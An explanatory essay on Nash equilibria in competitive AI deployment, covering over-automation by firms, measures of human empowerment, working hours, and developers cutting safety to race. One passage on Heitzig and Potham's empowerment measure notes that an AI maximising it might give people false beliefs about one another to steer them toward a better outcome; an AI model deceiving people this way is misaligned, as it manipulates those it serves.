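# Nash equilibria that leave people worse off under competitive AI deployment, and market designs that might change them

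## What does it mean for a Nash equilibrium to leave people worse off?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. The payoff may be money, safety, votes or anything else the player cares about. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random.

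In a Nash equilibrium, no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice, but the outcome can still be bad. For the companies that build AI, the firms that use it and the states that want it for their armies, the best choice depends on what the others do. A firm may replace its staff with software because its rivals are about to, and a developer may shorten its safety tests for the same reason. If everyone reasons this way, people can end up with less income, safety or influence than they would have had under mutual restraint, and sometimes the competitors themselves end up poorer. Economists and governance researchers have proposed taxes, permits, liability rules, new market rules and treaties to prevent this. Such a remedy lasts only if it makes the better outcome an equilibrium.

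### Two firms and a choice

Suppose Firm A and Firm B sell to the same public, and each employs one worker at a wage of 10. Each firm can keep its worker or automate the job with an AI system that costs 3, which saves 7. The workers spend their whole wage at the two firms, which share those sales equally, so each layoff costs each firm 5 in revenue. The numbers fit a model of automation in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). The table gives the change in profit for Firm A, then for Firm B, with total wages in brackets.

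| | B keeps | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0, 0 (wages 20) | −5, +2 (wages 10) |
| **A automates** | +2, −5 (wages 10) | −3, −3 (wages 0) |

If Firm B keeps its worker, Firm A gets 0 by keeping its own and +2 by automating. If B automates, A gets −5 by keeping its worker and −3 by automating. Automating is better by 2 either way, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice for a player whatever the others do. Firm B has the same payoffs. Both firms therefore automate, each ends up 3 worse off than at the start, and the workers lose all their wages, which total 20. Neither firm can fix this alone, because a firm that rehired while its rival stayed automated would drop from −3 to −5.

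Neither firm has made a mistake, and neither needs to guess what the other is thinking. The argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, according to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

Economists describe what has gone wrong using a test that goes back to Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another available outcome is better for someone and worse for no one, and Pareto-optimal when no available outcome dominates it. Mutual automation is Pareto-dominated here because if both firms kept their workers, each firm would be better off by 3 and the workers by 20.

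This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's dominant strategy leads to an outcome worse for all of them than mutual restraint. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The order of four payoffs defines the game. Defecting alone gives the highest payoff (+2 here), followed by mutual restraint (0), mutual defection (−3), and restraint while the other defects (−5). Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who first studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, seem to have valued it as a counterexample to the idea that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions.

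If the two firms took turns, each automating alone in half of the years, each would average −1.5 a year, which is worse than the 0 each would get if neither ever automated.

The Pareto test is weak, though. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, it rules out only mutual defection, so an outcome where only one player defects is Pareto-optimal. When only Firm A automates, the firms together lose 3 and the workers lose 10, but the outcome is still Pareto-optimal because any other outcome would leave Firm A worse off.

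### When the firms gain and the workers lose

If the workers instead spend only half of their wages with these two firms and the rest elsewhere, a layoff costs each firm 2.5 in sales rather than 5. The other assumptions, including wages, stay the same.

| | B keeps | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0, 0 (wages 20) | −2.5, +4.5 (wages 10) |
| **A automates** | +4.5, −2.5 (wages 10) | +2, +2 (wages 0) |

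Automating is still the dominant strategy. A firm that automates gets +4.5 instead of 0 when the rival keeps its worker, and +2 instead of −2.5 when the rival automates. Both firms therefore automate, as before, but this time each gains 2 and only the workers lose.

This equilibrium is Pareto-optimal because every alternative hurts somebody, even though the workers lose 20 and the firms' combined gain is 4. If both firms took their workers back, each firm would lose 2. If only one did, its result would fall from +2 to −2.5.

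The result of the Pareto test depends on whose payoffs it includes. If it includes only the two firms, the outcome with both workers employed is Pareto-dominated, so the layoffs look like an improvement for everyone. If it also includes the workers, both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, so the test cannot rank them. When an economist reports that a market outcome is "efficient" in this sense, the listener therefore learns very little without knowing whose payoffs were included.

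Pareto-optimality is also not a test of fairness. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, a review of systems in which several AI programs learn side by side, list fairness as a separate criterion for this reason. One of their formulas multiplies the players' payoffs, so a very low payoff for any player pulls the score down. The formula still trades equality off against total payoff, since a split of 10 and 1 scores 10 while an even split of 3 and 3 scores 9. They add that other definitions could give equality more weight. Choosing among these definitions requires a moral judgment.

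The word "available" in the definition also matters. Suppose that each worker could offer their employer 5, out of the money they now spend elsewhere, on condition that the firm keeps them on. If its rival kept its workers, a firm would then get +5 from keeping its own and +4.5 from automating. If its rival automated, it would get +2.5 from keeping and +2 from automating. Both firms would therefore keep their workers. Each firm would be up 5, and the workers would have 10 between them instead of nothing, though they would give up half their pay to keep their jobs. Mutual automation is therefore Pareto-dominated if such a bargain can be enforced, so whether an equilibrium is Pareto-dominated can depend on which contracts the law allows and courts enforce.

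### Three structures, three kinds of remedy

The two tables look similar, and everyone automates in both, but the games they describe need different remedies. A third kind of game needs yet another.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the players would all like to be held to restraint, but each would break a promise that nothing enforces. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas stress that talk does not help, because two firms can agree that mutual restraint would raise both their profits and each will still find automating more profitable. A change in the payoffs can help, as can a commitment device, which penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible. In the original example, automating earns a firm exactly 2 more than keeping the worker, whatever the rival does, so any reliable penalty above 2 for automating would make keeping the worker the dominant strategy.

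A coordination game has several equilibria, and the good one holds if each player expects the others to choose it. A standard example is the stag hunt, which Brilliant's online lesson *Game Theory* describes as having two Nash equilibria. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, so a hunter who doubts that the other will help goes after smaller prey instead.

The two firms can also face this structure. Suppose the original numbers hold, except that automating alone brings −1 instead of +2 because customers resent a firm that automates while its rival does not. The payoff when both firms automate is unchanged, because customers then have nowhere else to go.

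| | B keeps | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| **A automates** | −1, −5 | −3, −3 |

Now each firm wants to keep its worker if its rival does the same, and to automate if its rival automates. This gives two equilibria, one where both keep their workers and one where both automate. Both firms prefer the first, but reaching it takes trust, because a firm does better by keeping its worker only if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above two in three. Talks, public pledges or open books can build that trust, and a firm that believes its rival's pledge has no reason to break its own. Punishment is unnecessary, and a tax would be a heavier measure than mutual suspicion calls for.

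With many players, whether a situation is a dilemma or a coordination problem can depend on what the players know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes supporters of a candidate who must each decide whether to vote. If everyone knows exactly how many others will turn out, there is a good equilibrium in which just enough people vote, because the candidate would lose if any one of them stayed at home, and a bad equilibrium in which nobody votes. Without that information, the good equilibrium disappears, because a single vote is almost certain to be either futile or superfluous, which makes staying at home the dominant choice. Better information can therefore sometimes turn a dilemma into a coordination problem, which is easier to solve.

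A Nash equilibrium can also harm people who are not players. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the choice an externality. In the original example, a firm that automates imposes a cost of 5 on its rival and 10 on its worker. Because the firms harm each other, they have a reason to make a binding pact not to automate, which would also save the workers' jobs. In the variant, the same two firms would agree to automate if they negotiated. More trust between them would not help the workers, and a stronger commitment device would only bind the firms more tightly to the outcome that hurts the workers. A remedy has to make the firms bear the cost of the layoffs or give the workers a say in the decision.

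Real competition over AI probably mixes all three. Two developers may be in a prisoner's dilemma with each other over safety testing while both impose risks on the public, which is not a player in the game. An agreement that suits the developers could then leave much of the public's risk unchanged.

### Why empowerment is not the same as income

We have so far measured the workers' loss in wages, because money is easy to put in a table. People can also lose human empowerment, their ability to affect their own lives and the institutions they live under. Income contributes to it, since a person with savings can move house, refuse a bad job or hire a lawyer. But a policy that restores people's income won't necessarily restore their empowerment.

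In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *Poverty analysis should go beyond income level*, the economist Amartya Sen questioned measuring poverty by counting the people whose income falls below a line. His work on "capabilities", roughly what a person is able to do and be, underlies much of the later writing on empowerment. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) compares a wealthy but housebound person with a poor but mobile one. Each can do things the other cannot, so we can't rank their power without deciding how much each ability counts.

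Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee for themselves whatever another party does. By that standard, a laid-off worker whose full wage is replaced by a government payment has less power than before if the government can stop the payment at will. The difference between receiving an income and being able to guarantee it also matters for whole populations. It is central to the worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions come to need them less.

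People can also lose power while their income stays the same. In Oberman's example, a driver starts asking an AI assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later cannot work out the route alone, even though the driver's goals have not changed.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to turn this kind of power into a number. Their aim is an objective that an AI system could follow without knowing what any particular person wants. They begin with a wide set of goals that a person might conceivably have. For each goal *g* they estimate C(*g*), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate takes account of human error and of what other people are likely to do. A person's power, in bits, is then

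I = log₂ Σ C(*g*)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ is a number above 1, for which they suggest 2. Someone who can choose for certain among eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power, and someone with a single possible future has none.

The exponent makes reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. With ζ set to 2 and the discount left out, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has more possible outcomes but less power over which one happens. This person can reach each outcome with probability one half, so the four squared probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

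Heitzig and Potham then combine the scores of everyone affected, using a parameter ξ to set how strongly the result favours those who have least. At ξ = 3, taking one person from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain, however large, to seven others who start at 1 bit. They concede that this may seem extreme but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. It differs sharply from the Pareto test, which mutual automation in the variant passes because two firms gain a little.

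The measure is a proposal, worked out in small theoretical cases. Heitzig and Potham did not study a person's capability to influence other people's power, which is much of political influence. Maximising the measure may also lead an AI system to do things most people would not call empowering. They point out that in a dilemma or coordination game with bad equilibria, the system might give people false beliefs about one another because those beliefs would lead them to a better outcome.

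A rival measure ignores goals and quantifies, again in bits, how much a person's actions can change the future state of the world. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an assistant maximising this measure might offer someone a control panel with countless settings that affect nothing the person could want. In the paper's simulations of random environments, the measures compared tended to rise and fall together, but they agreed on which situation was best only about half the time. The paper does not claim that any of them is a safe objective for an AI system by itself. A claim that a policy "preserves human power" therefore depends much more on the definition used than a claim about wages does.

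Studies of how people actually use AI need less mathematics and are narrower in scope. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, focuses on effects on individuals that profits and wages would not measure. It counts people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that, among other things, their beliefs about reality are inaccurate. The study found users treating the assistant as an authority, and assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's own values, which users then appeared to follow word for word. The potential for disempowerment became more common over time in data from user feedback, though the study could not establish why.

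### Two senses of "sustainable"

People who call an economic arrangement sustainable may mean that it will last, or that it will stay good for those who live under it. Under competition, an arrangement can last without staying good for them.

In the game-theoretic sense, a sustainable outcome is an equilibrium that remains one as rivals enter and AI improves. The second condition is hard to meet. If the AI system in the original example cost 6 per job instead of 3, automating would save a firm 4 but lose it 5 in sales, so neither firm would automate and both workers would keep their jobs without regulation. If the price of AI then fell below 5, the saving would exceed the loss and both firms would automate. A new competitor could have the same effect even if the technology didn't change. With three equal firms, each would bear only a third of the sales lost to a layoff, about 3.3, so a saving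 of 4 would make automation profitable.

The other sense concerns people's position over time. Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI system could be required never to let its long-term measure of human power decline, or never to let it fall below its starting level, but they warn that this may be impossible. We also can't judge whether an outcome is stable by whether it protects people's position. In the variant, mutual automation is highly stable, because cheaper AI and more rivals only strengthen each firm's reason to automate, but it leaves the workers with no wages. If both firms keep their workers, wages are protected, but either firm gains 4.5 by switching to automation.

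Preserving people's position also depends on whether they can keep or regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how much effective influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the estimated chance that they will keep it or win it back. People could have little influence now and later recover it, or have a lot while losing the means to recover it. They might also keep formal authority after losing the influence that once came with it.

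## Why would firms automate more than is good for their own owners and workers?

A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving but loses only part of the spending that the worker's wage paid for. Its rivals lose the rest. In the two-firm example, where a firm could only keep its worker or automate the job, this made automating the dominant strategy. The full model, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas published in March 2026, allows any number of firms and lets each choose what share of its work to automate. It can therefore be used to calculate how far firms go beyond the best share, and what would have to change for them to stop at that share.

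### What one more automated task does to profit

The sector has N identical firms with L tasks each. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, which is lower, so automating a task saves the firm

s = w − c.

Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products. Those who lose a task recover a fraction η of the lost pay from a new job, a government payment or some other source. Each automated task therefore takes

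ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

out of the sector's sales. The firms produce equal amounts and sell at the same price, so they share total sales equally and each of them loses ℓ/N. The firm that automated the task loses no more revenue than any of the others.

Fitting AI into a firm also costs money, and each further task costs more than the last. If firm *i* automates a share αᵢ of its tasks, the model puts this cost at (k/2)αᵢ² per task, where k sets how steeply it rises. The firm's profit is then

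πᵢ = Π₀ + L[sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − (k/2)αᵢ²],

where Π₀ is its profit if nobody automates and ᾱ is the average share automated across all the firms.

The firm's own choice counts in full in the saving but moves the average by only one part in N. One more automated task therefore adds s − ℓ/N − kαᵢ to its profit. The firm keeps automating until this reaches zero, which gives the equilibrium rate

(s − ℓ/N)/k.

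This formula does not include rivals' choices. If rivals automate more, the firm earns less, but its best automation rate does not change, so that rate is a dominant strategy.

An owner who held all N firms would lose the whole of ℓ on each automated task and would stop earlier, at the joint optimum

(s − ℓ)/k.

Subtracting one rate from the other gives the over-automation gap:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

These formulas hold as long as both rates lie between 0 and 1. If a formula gives a negative rate, firms automate nothing, and if it gives a rate above 1, they automate everything.

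Suppose there are seven firms, k is 1, and a task costs 1 when a worker does it and 0.3 when AI does. Workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30% of any pay they lose. Automating a task then saves a firm 0.7 and reduces spending in the sector by 0.35, but the firm itself bears only 0.05 of that loss. Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would maximize their joint profit. Both owners and workers would be better off at 35%. Profit per task would be 0.061 above the no-automation level rather than 0.016, and worker income, including what displaced workers recover, would be 0.755 of its starting level rather than 0.545.

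The two-firm example is the same model with no integration cost (k = 0). It uses w = 10, c = 3, λ = 1, η = 0 and N = 2, so automating saves a firm 7 and removes 10 of spending, of which each firm loses 5. Because k is zero, firms go from automating nothing to automating everything as soon as automation is profitable. As in the earlier table, profit is 7 − 5 = 2 for a firm that automates alone and 7 − 10 = −3 for each firm if both automate.

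The 35% benchmark puts no weight on workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose it as the weakest case for intervention, yet moving from no automation to 35% reduces workers' income by almost a quarter. They also work out the best rate for a planner who cares about both owners and workers. With the numbers above, a planner who put a third of the weight on worker income and two thirds on profit would allow no automation. People who agree on everything else in the model may therefore still disagree about how much automation is too much, because they weight worker income differently.

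Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest detecting the problem by looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, because in standard models a technology that cuts costs raises profits. Such a fall would be striking evidence, but firms can automate too much without it. In the seven-firm example, profits rise slightly even though firms automate nearly twice the best share. Profits fall below their starting level only if the saving s is less than ℓ(2 − 1/N), which is about twice the lost spending in a market with many firms.

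### More rivals, better AI

Each additional rival reduces the share of the lost spending that a firm bears itself. The table changes only the number of firms from the seven-firm example.

| Firms | Share of tasks automated | Profit per task above the no-automation level | Worker income (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 | 0.633 |
| 7 | 65% | 0.016 | 0.545 |
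| 50 | 69.3% | 0.002 | 0.515 |

In the model, a firm with no rivals does not over-automate, because it bears all the lost sales itself. The first few rivals cause most of the excess. Going from one firm to two adds 17.5 points of automation, while going from seven to fifty adds about four. The model therefore suggests that over-automation is more of a problem in fragmented industries such as customer support, where thousands of firms are replacing staff at once, than at dominant technology companies.

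In this example, better AI widens the gap between how much firms automate and the joint optimum if it produces more, but not if it is only cheaper. If the cost of AI fell from 0.3 to 0.1, firms would automate 85% of tasks and the joint optimum would be 55%. Workers would lose more, but the gap would still be 30 points.

When AI gets more done per task than a worker, a firm that automates faster than its rivals produces more and takes a larger share of sales. All the firms pursue this gain, but because they automate equally, their shares don't change. The joint optimum doesn't change either, because total spending depends on people's incomes, not on how much the firms produce. Suppose each of the seven firms has one unit of work, the sector's workers spend 3.5 in total before any automation, and its other customers spend 10. The firms automate 78% of their tasks if AI produces 10% more per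 task than a worker, and 97% if it produces 30% more, while the joint optimum is 35% in both cases.

### Why entry and falling wages do not fix it

Over-automation lowers profits, which might drive firms out of the market until those that remain bear enough of the damage to stop over-automating. Whether this happens depends on the cost of entry.

In the previous section's example, where AI costs 6 and a worker costs 10, two firms keep their workers but three would automate. If other customers spend 30, the two firms earn 15 each. If a third firm entered, all three would automate and each would earn 30/3 − 6 = 4. When setting up a firm costs 8, nobody enters, even though a third firm would have earned 10 if everyone had kept their workers. The threat of automation deters entry, which keeps the workers employed and protects the two firms from competition. When setting up a firm costs only 2,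 the third firm enters and all three automate.

With integration costs, automation grows gradually with the number of firms, so this sharp barrier disappears. After entry, each firm still bears 1/N of the damage, where N is the number of firms the market settles on. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tried a grid of parameter values, and in over 94% of the cases that met their conditions, entry raised the number of firms past the point where automation starts.

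Falling wages do more to narrow the gap. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which lowers pay, so replacing a worker saves less. Suppose pay per task in the seven-firm market settles at 0.6 instead of 1. Automating a task then saves 0.3 and reduces spending by 0.21, so firms automate 27% of tasks, when 9% would be best at that wage. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18, and many more people keep their jobs. But total worker income falls to about 0.49 of its original level, compared with 0.545 when pay held steady and firms automated 65% of tasks.

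AI could also change how many rivals there are. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish an AI system's competence at tasks from its ability to coordinate with other workers, human or AI. Coordination limits how large a firm can usefully grow. In their worked example, output per worker peaks at a firm size of

1.75/(1 − y) − 1,

where y is the average coordination score of the firm's workers. A score of 0.75, which they give to most of their human workers, makes six the best size. A score of 0.95 would make it 34, and above 1 there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. AI that coordinates well could therefore lead to a few very large firms, each bearing much of the demand it destroys. More competent AI without better coordination can make firms smaller, which would tend to push the gap the other way. They stress that these are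 scenarios and not forecasts. A market with few firms would not save most of the jobs either, since human employment in their model can fall suddenly when AI firms outcompete human ones.

### Where the money goes

Finviz reports that Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research objected to a Citrini Research scenario in which AI sets off a "doom loop", arguing that production creates income and someone will probably spend it. The objection also applies to *The AI Layoff Trap*, because in its basic version owners spend none of their profit in the sector.

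In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, if owners spend half of their profit in the sector, the seven firms behave as though there were only four of them and automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%. This reduces the excess automation but does not eliminate it, because each firm still receives only a seventh of whatever owners spend.

This argument works for one sector but is less convincing for a whole economy. They argue that a one-sector model understates the problem, because people who lose their jobs in one industry buy less from every industry. But the money saved by automating also moves between industries. If the owner of a call center spends it on a new building, construction workers earn it. Total spending falls only if those who gain the income spend or invest less of it than those who lost it would have, and if nothing else, such as lower interest rates, makes up the difference. The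 basic model assumes that owners spend less and has no interest rate, so it cannot show whether total spending would fall across a whole economy.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses a model in which the interest rate adjusts. As firms in the model automate, low-skilled workers earn less and high-skilled workers earn more, a split that cannot appear in a model where all workers are alike. The paper cautions against explaining one of its main comparisons by lost demand alone, because automation in the model also changes productivity, depreciation and the mix of skills.

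In the basic Layoff Trap model, falling prices offset part of workers' lost income. AI produces exactly as much per task as a worker, so output stays the same while spending falls, and prices have to come down. If outside customers spend 10, as before, prices fall by about 12% when the seven firms automate 65% of their tasks. Worker income is then about 62% of its starting level measured in the sector's own goods, compared with 54.5% in money terms. That is still well below the 81% workers would have at the joint optimum, so the conclusion about workers holds.

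Over-automation does not make everyone worse off. Outside customers gain because their budget stays the same and they pay lower prices. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto-dominated if only owners and workers count, but not if these customers count too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge part of this. They note that their measure, which adds up money, understates what people gain from cheaper goods when AI is more productive, and they say they do not claim that more productive AI lowers total welfare.

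### How fast people find new work

The assumption about re-employment matters most. If displaced workers recover all of their lost pay, η is 1, the lost spending is zero and the gap disappears. If they move into better-paid jobs, η is above 1 and firms automate too little, because each automated task adds to the sector's sales but the firm that automates gets only a fraction of the increase. With η at 1.2, the seven firms would automate 71% of tasks, when 80% would be best.

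Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this reversal is possible, citing the skilled jobs that come with building data centers and power plants. They consider it unlikely for most economies because displaced workers in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Still, η should rise as people retrain and new occupations appear, which a single-period model leaves out. The revised abstract, quoted in Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes and AI*, places the model in "a transitioning economy" and no longer presents an automation tax as the only policy that can correct the problem.

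This is a more modest claim than some readers have taken from the paper. The economist Chris Blattman called the paper "hard proof" of a coming economic disaster, according to Raw Story's *Economist flags 'hard proof' of imminent economic collapse*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that they have identified a vulnerability, not diagnosed a crisis, and that displacement has not yet reached the scale at which the effect would be visible. Their proof shows that firms over-automate when η is low, but it doesn't establish how low η is.

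Other researchers have asked what happens if η is not fixed. If displaced workers crowd one another out of new jobs, a firm's best automation rate depends on how many people its rivals lay off. Displaced workers may also lose skills, and *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds this skill loss to the model. Takuma Kimura, whose own extension makes η depend on what firms do, suggested that this might change nothing when all firms are alike. In that case, the equilibrium, the joint optimum and the corrective tax do stay the same. But when some firms automate more than others, the total loss is larger than in the original model.

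### When the same pressures lead to a different game

Automating is a dominant strategy in the Layoff Trap partly because firms in the model pay for both workers and AI by the task, so falling sales do not change which is cheaper. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) keeps the lost spending but treats a human team as a fixed overhead, while firms pay for AI according to how much they use.

Suppose a team costs 10 however much the firm sells, and AI costs 0.12 per sale. If other firms keep their teams, people have money to spend and the firm makes 100 sales. AI would cost it 12, so it keeps its team. If the other firms automate, the firm makes only 70 sales. AI would then cost 8.40, so it automates too. Each firm does best by doing what the others do, which makes this a coordination game. A firm has a dominant strategy again when the loss of sales is too small to change which option is cheaper.

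The difference matters for policy because trust between firms could protect jobs here but not in the Layoff Trap. Which description fits an industry better depends on factors such as how quickly its firms can cut payroll when sales fall and whether they pay for AI by use or by subscription.

Firms can also over-automate when demand does not fall. Junior lawyers learn by reviewing contracts, and junior consultants by doing the analysis that their seniors present. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people become managers only after learning through such tasks. The skills are useful across the industry, and other firms would have hired many of the people who learned them, so a firm that automates its entry-level work bears very little of the resulting loss of future talent.

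When people can learn a great deal on the job, the model can have two long-run equilibria. In the high-learning equilibrium, firms automate little, entry-level workers earn less, and many of them become skilled managers. In the low-learning equilibrium, firms automate most or all of the entry-level work. Any workers who still do it earn more, but people learn little or nothing. The economy produces more in the high-learning equilibrium, and people starting their careers can expect to be better off overall. When AI gets cheaper, managers in the high-learning equilibrium use it to create new tasks, which gives beginners more to learn from. In the low-learning equilibrium, cheaper AI removes the tasks that remain.

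Firms' profits are about the same in both equilibria. The extra savings from automation roughly cancel what firms lose by having fewer new products, so workers bear nearly all of the loss. This undermines a hopeful implication of the Layoff Trap, that owners would support enforced restraint because they would earn more. If lost learning is the larger problem, owners have almost nothing to gain from a change, and pressure for one would have to come from workers or the government. A uniform tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks.

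### Why higher productivity does not lead to shorter hours

If AI lets one person do the work of two, a firm could keep both workers and shorten their hours. The economist Alex Tabarrok told Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong*, that less work could mean a shorter week, more holidays or a longer retirement rather than unemployment. A three-day week for everyone would reduce total working hours by as much as 40% unemployment would.

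For a firm deciding on its own, shortening the work week is very different from laying people off. If it shortens the week without cutting pay, it saves nothing on wages, while a rival that lays people off lowers its wage bill. If it cuts pay along with hours, it saves on wages, but its workers then have less to spend, just as they would after layoffs.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) models a related choice. When productivity rises, each firm can either expand its output or hold back so its workers can work fewer hours. The model holds workers' pay and total market revenue fixed, so a firm that expands can gain sales only at its rivals' expense. When all firms expand, they compete for the same revenue as before, and hours stay long.

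Dasdan shows that this is a trap if and only if every firm satisfies an inequality involving its hours and its market share. In a trap, the only equilibrium is for every firm to expand, although every firm and every worker would be better off if all firms held back. Dasdan checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

The proof does not show whether real markets meet the condition. Dasdan starts from John Maynard Keynes's 1930 suggestion that people might work 15 hours a week within a century, or about 780 hours a year. In 2024, average annual hours per worker ranged from about 1,330 to over 2,200 across the countries in OECD figures. Output per hour in the United States rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, while annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000.

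But people bought that extra output. Total sales grew substantially over those decades, so the assumption of fixed revenue fits the period poorly, and many people may have preferred more goods to more free time. Annual working hours in industrialized countries also fell over a longer span, from more than 3,000 in 1870 to between 1,350 and 1,900 in 2000.

The difference in working hours between Europe and the United States is better evidence that individual preference is not the whole explanation. A 2005 study by Alesina and colleagues, which Dasdan cites, attributed most of the difference to labor regulations that European unions had campaigned for under the slogan "work less, work all". Those rules applied to competing firms at the same time, so a firm that shortened its hours did not have to worry about rivals keeping longer ones.

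## Why do AI developers race when going slower would be safer for all of them?

AI developers face an imbalance over safety much like the one firms face over layoffs. A developer that moves faster keeps the whole advantage of being ahead, while its rivals and everyone else share the danger. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, as saying he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

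In some economists' models of this situation, a developer gains by racing no matter what its rivals do, while in others it races only because it expects them to race.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

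A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams all choose the same *s* and none knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. The cost is an extra ε of disaster risk in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway, or ε/*n*. The two are equal when

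s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Two teams that started at complete safety would move down to 0.5 in steps. Each team's best reply to a fully safe rival is a safety level of about 0.82, the best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, and the best reply to 0.70 is 0.62. Once both teams reach 0.5, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, half of what it would get if both had stayed fully safe.

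In practice, this works like a prisoner's dilemma. The teams would all prefer complete safety, but any of them would gain by breaking a promise to keep to it. It is not quite a true prisoner's dilemma, because a team's best safety level depends on its rival's, so no team has a dominant strategy.

The result depends on how much a team can gain by taking risks. If μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams' knowledge affects the result, in a direction they had not expected. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum.

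| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and so does a leading team that knows a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually increases the risk. But when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, more teams make it less likely that the winner is a weak one that took risks. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

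### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In Armstrong's model, the only drawback of safety for a team is a lower score. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. They compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending more on safety lowers the risk of "doom", the paper's word for a catastrophe that harms every firm, but it leaves less for speed and so reduces the firm's chance of getting to AGI first.

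When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. Firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive until the market reaches a critical size and negative beyond it, but they still race. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe caused by others whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

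A simplified example, with invented numbers and formulas, shows how these results can fit together. Identical firms divide a pool of resources equally, and each spends a share *a* on speed and the rest on safety. AGI would take a year on average if the whole pool went to speed, and two years if half did. The winner's AGI causes doom with probability *p* = *a*/2. If it is safe, the winner gains 100 and the other firms gain nothing. If it causes doom, every firm loses 100. Firms discount the future by 10% a year.

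Extra spending on speed gives a firm another chance of reaching AGI, worth 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 100 − 200*p*. It also makes the firm's AGI less safe in all the cases where it would have won already, which costs the firm a further 200*p*. And reaching AGI ends the race, so the firm gives up *U*, the payoff it expects while the race continues. It stops moving money from safety to speed when

100 − 400p = U.

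If *U* is zero, *p* is 25% and firms spend half their resources on speed. The number of firms determines what *U* is.

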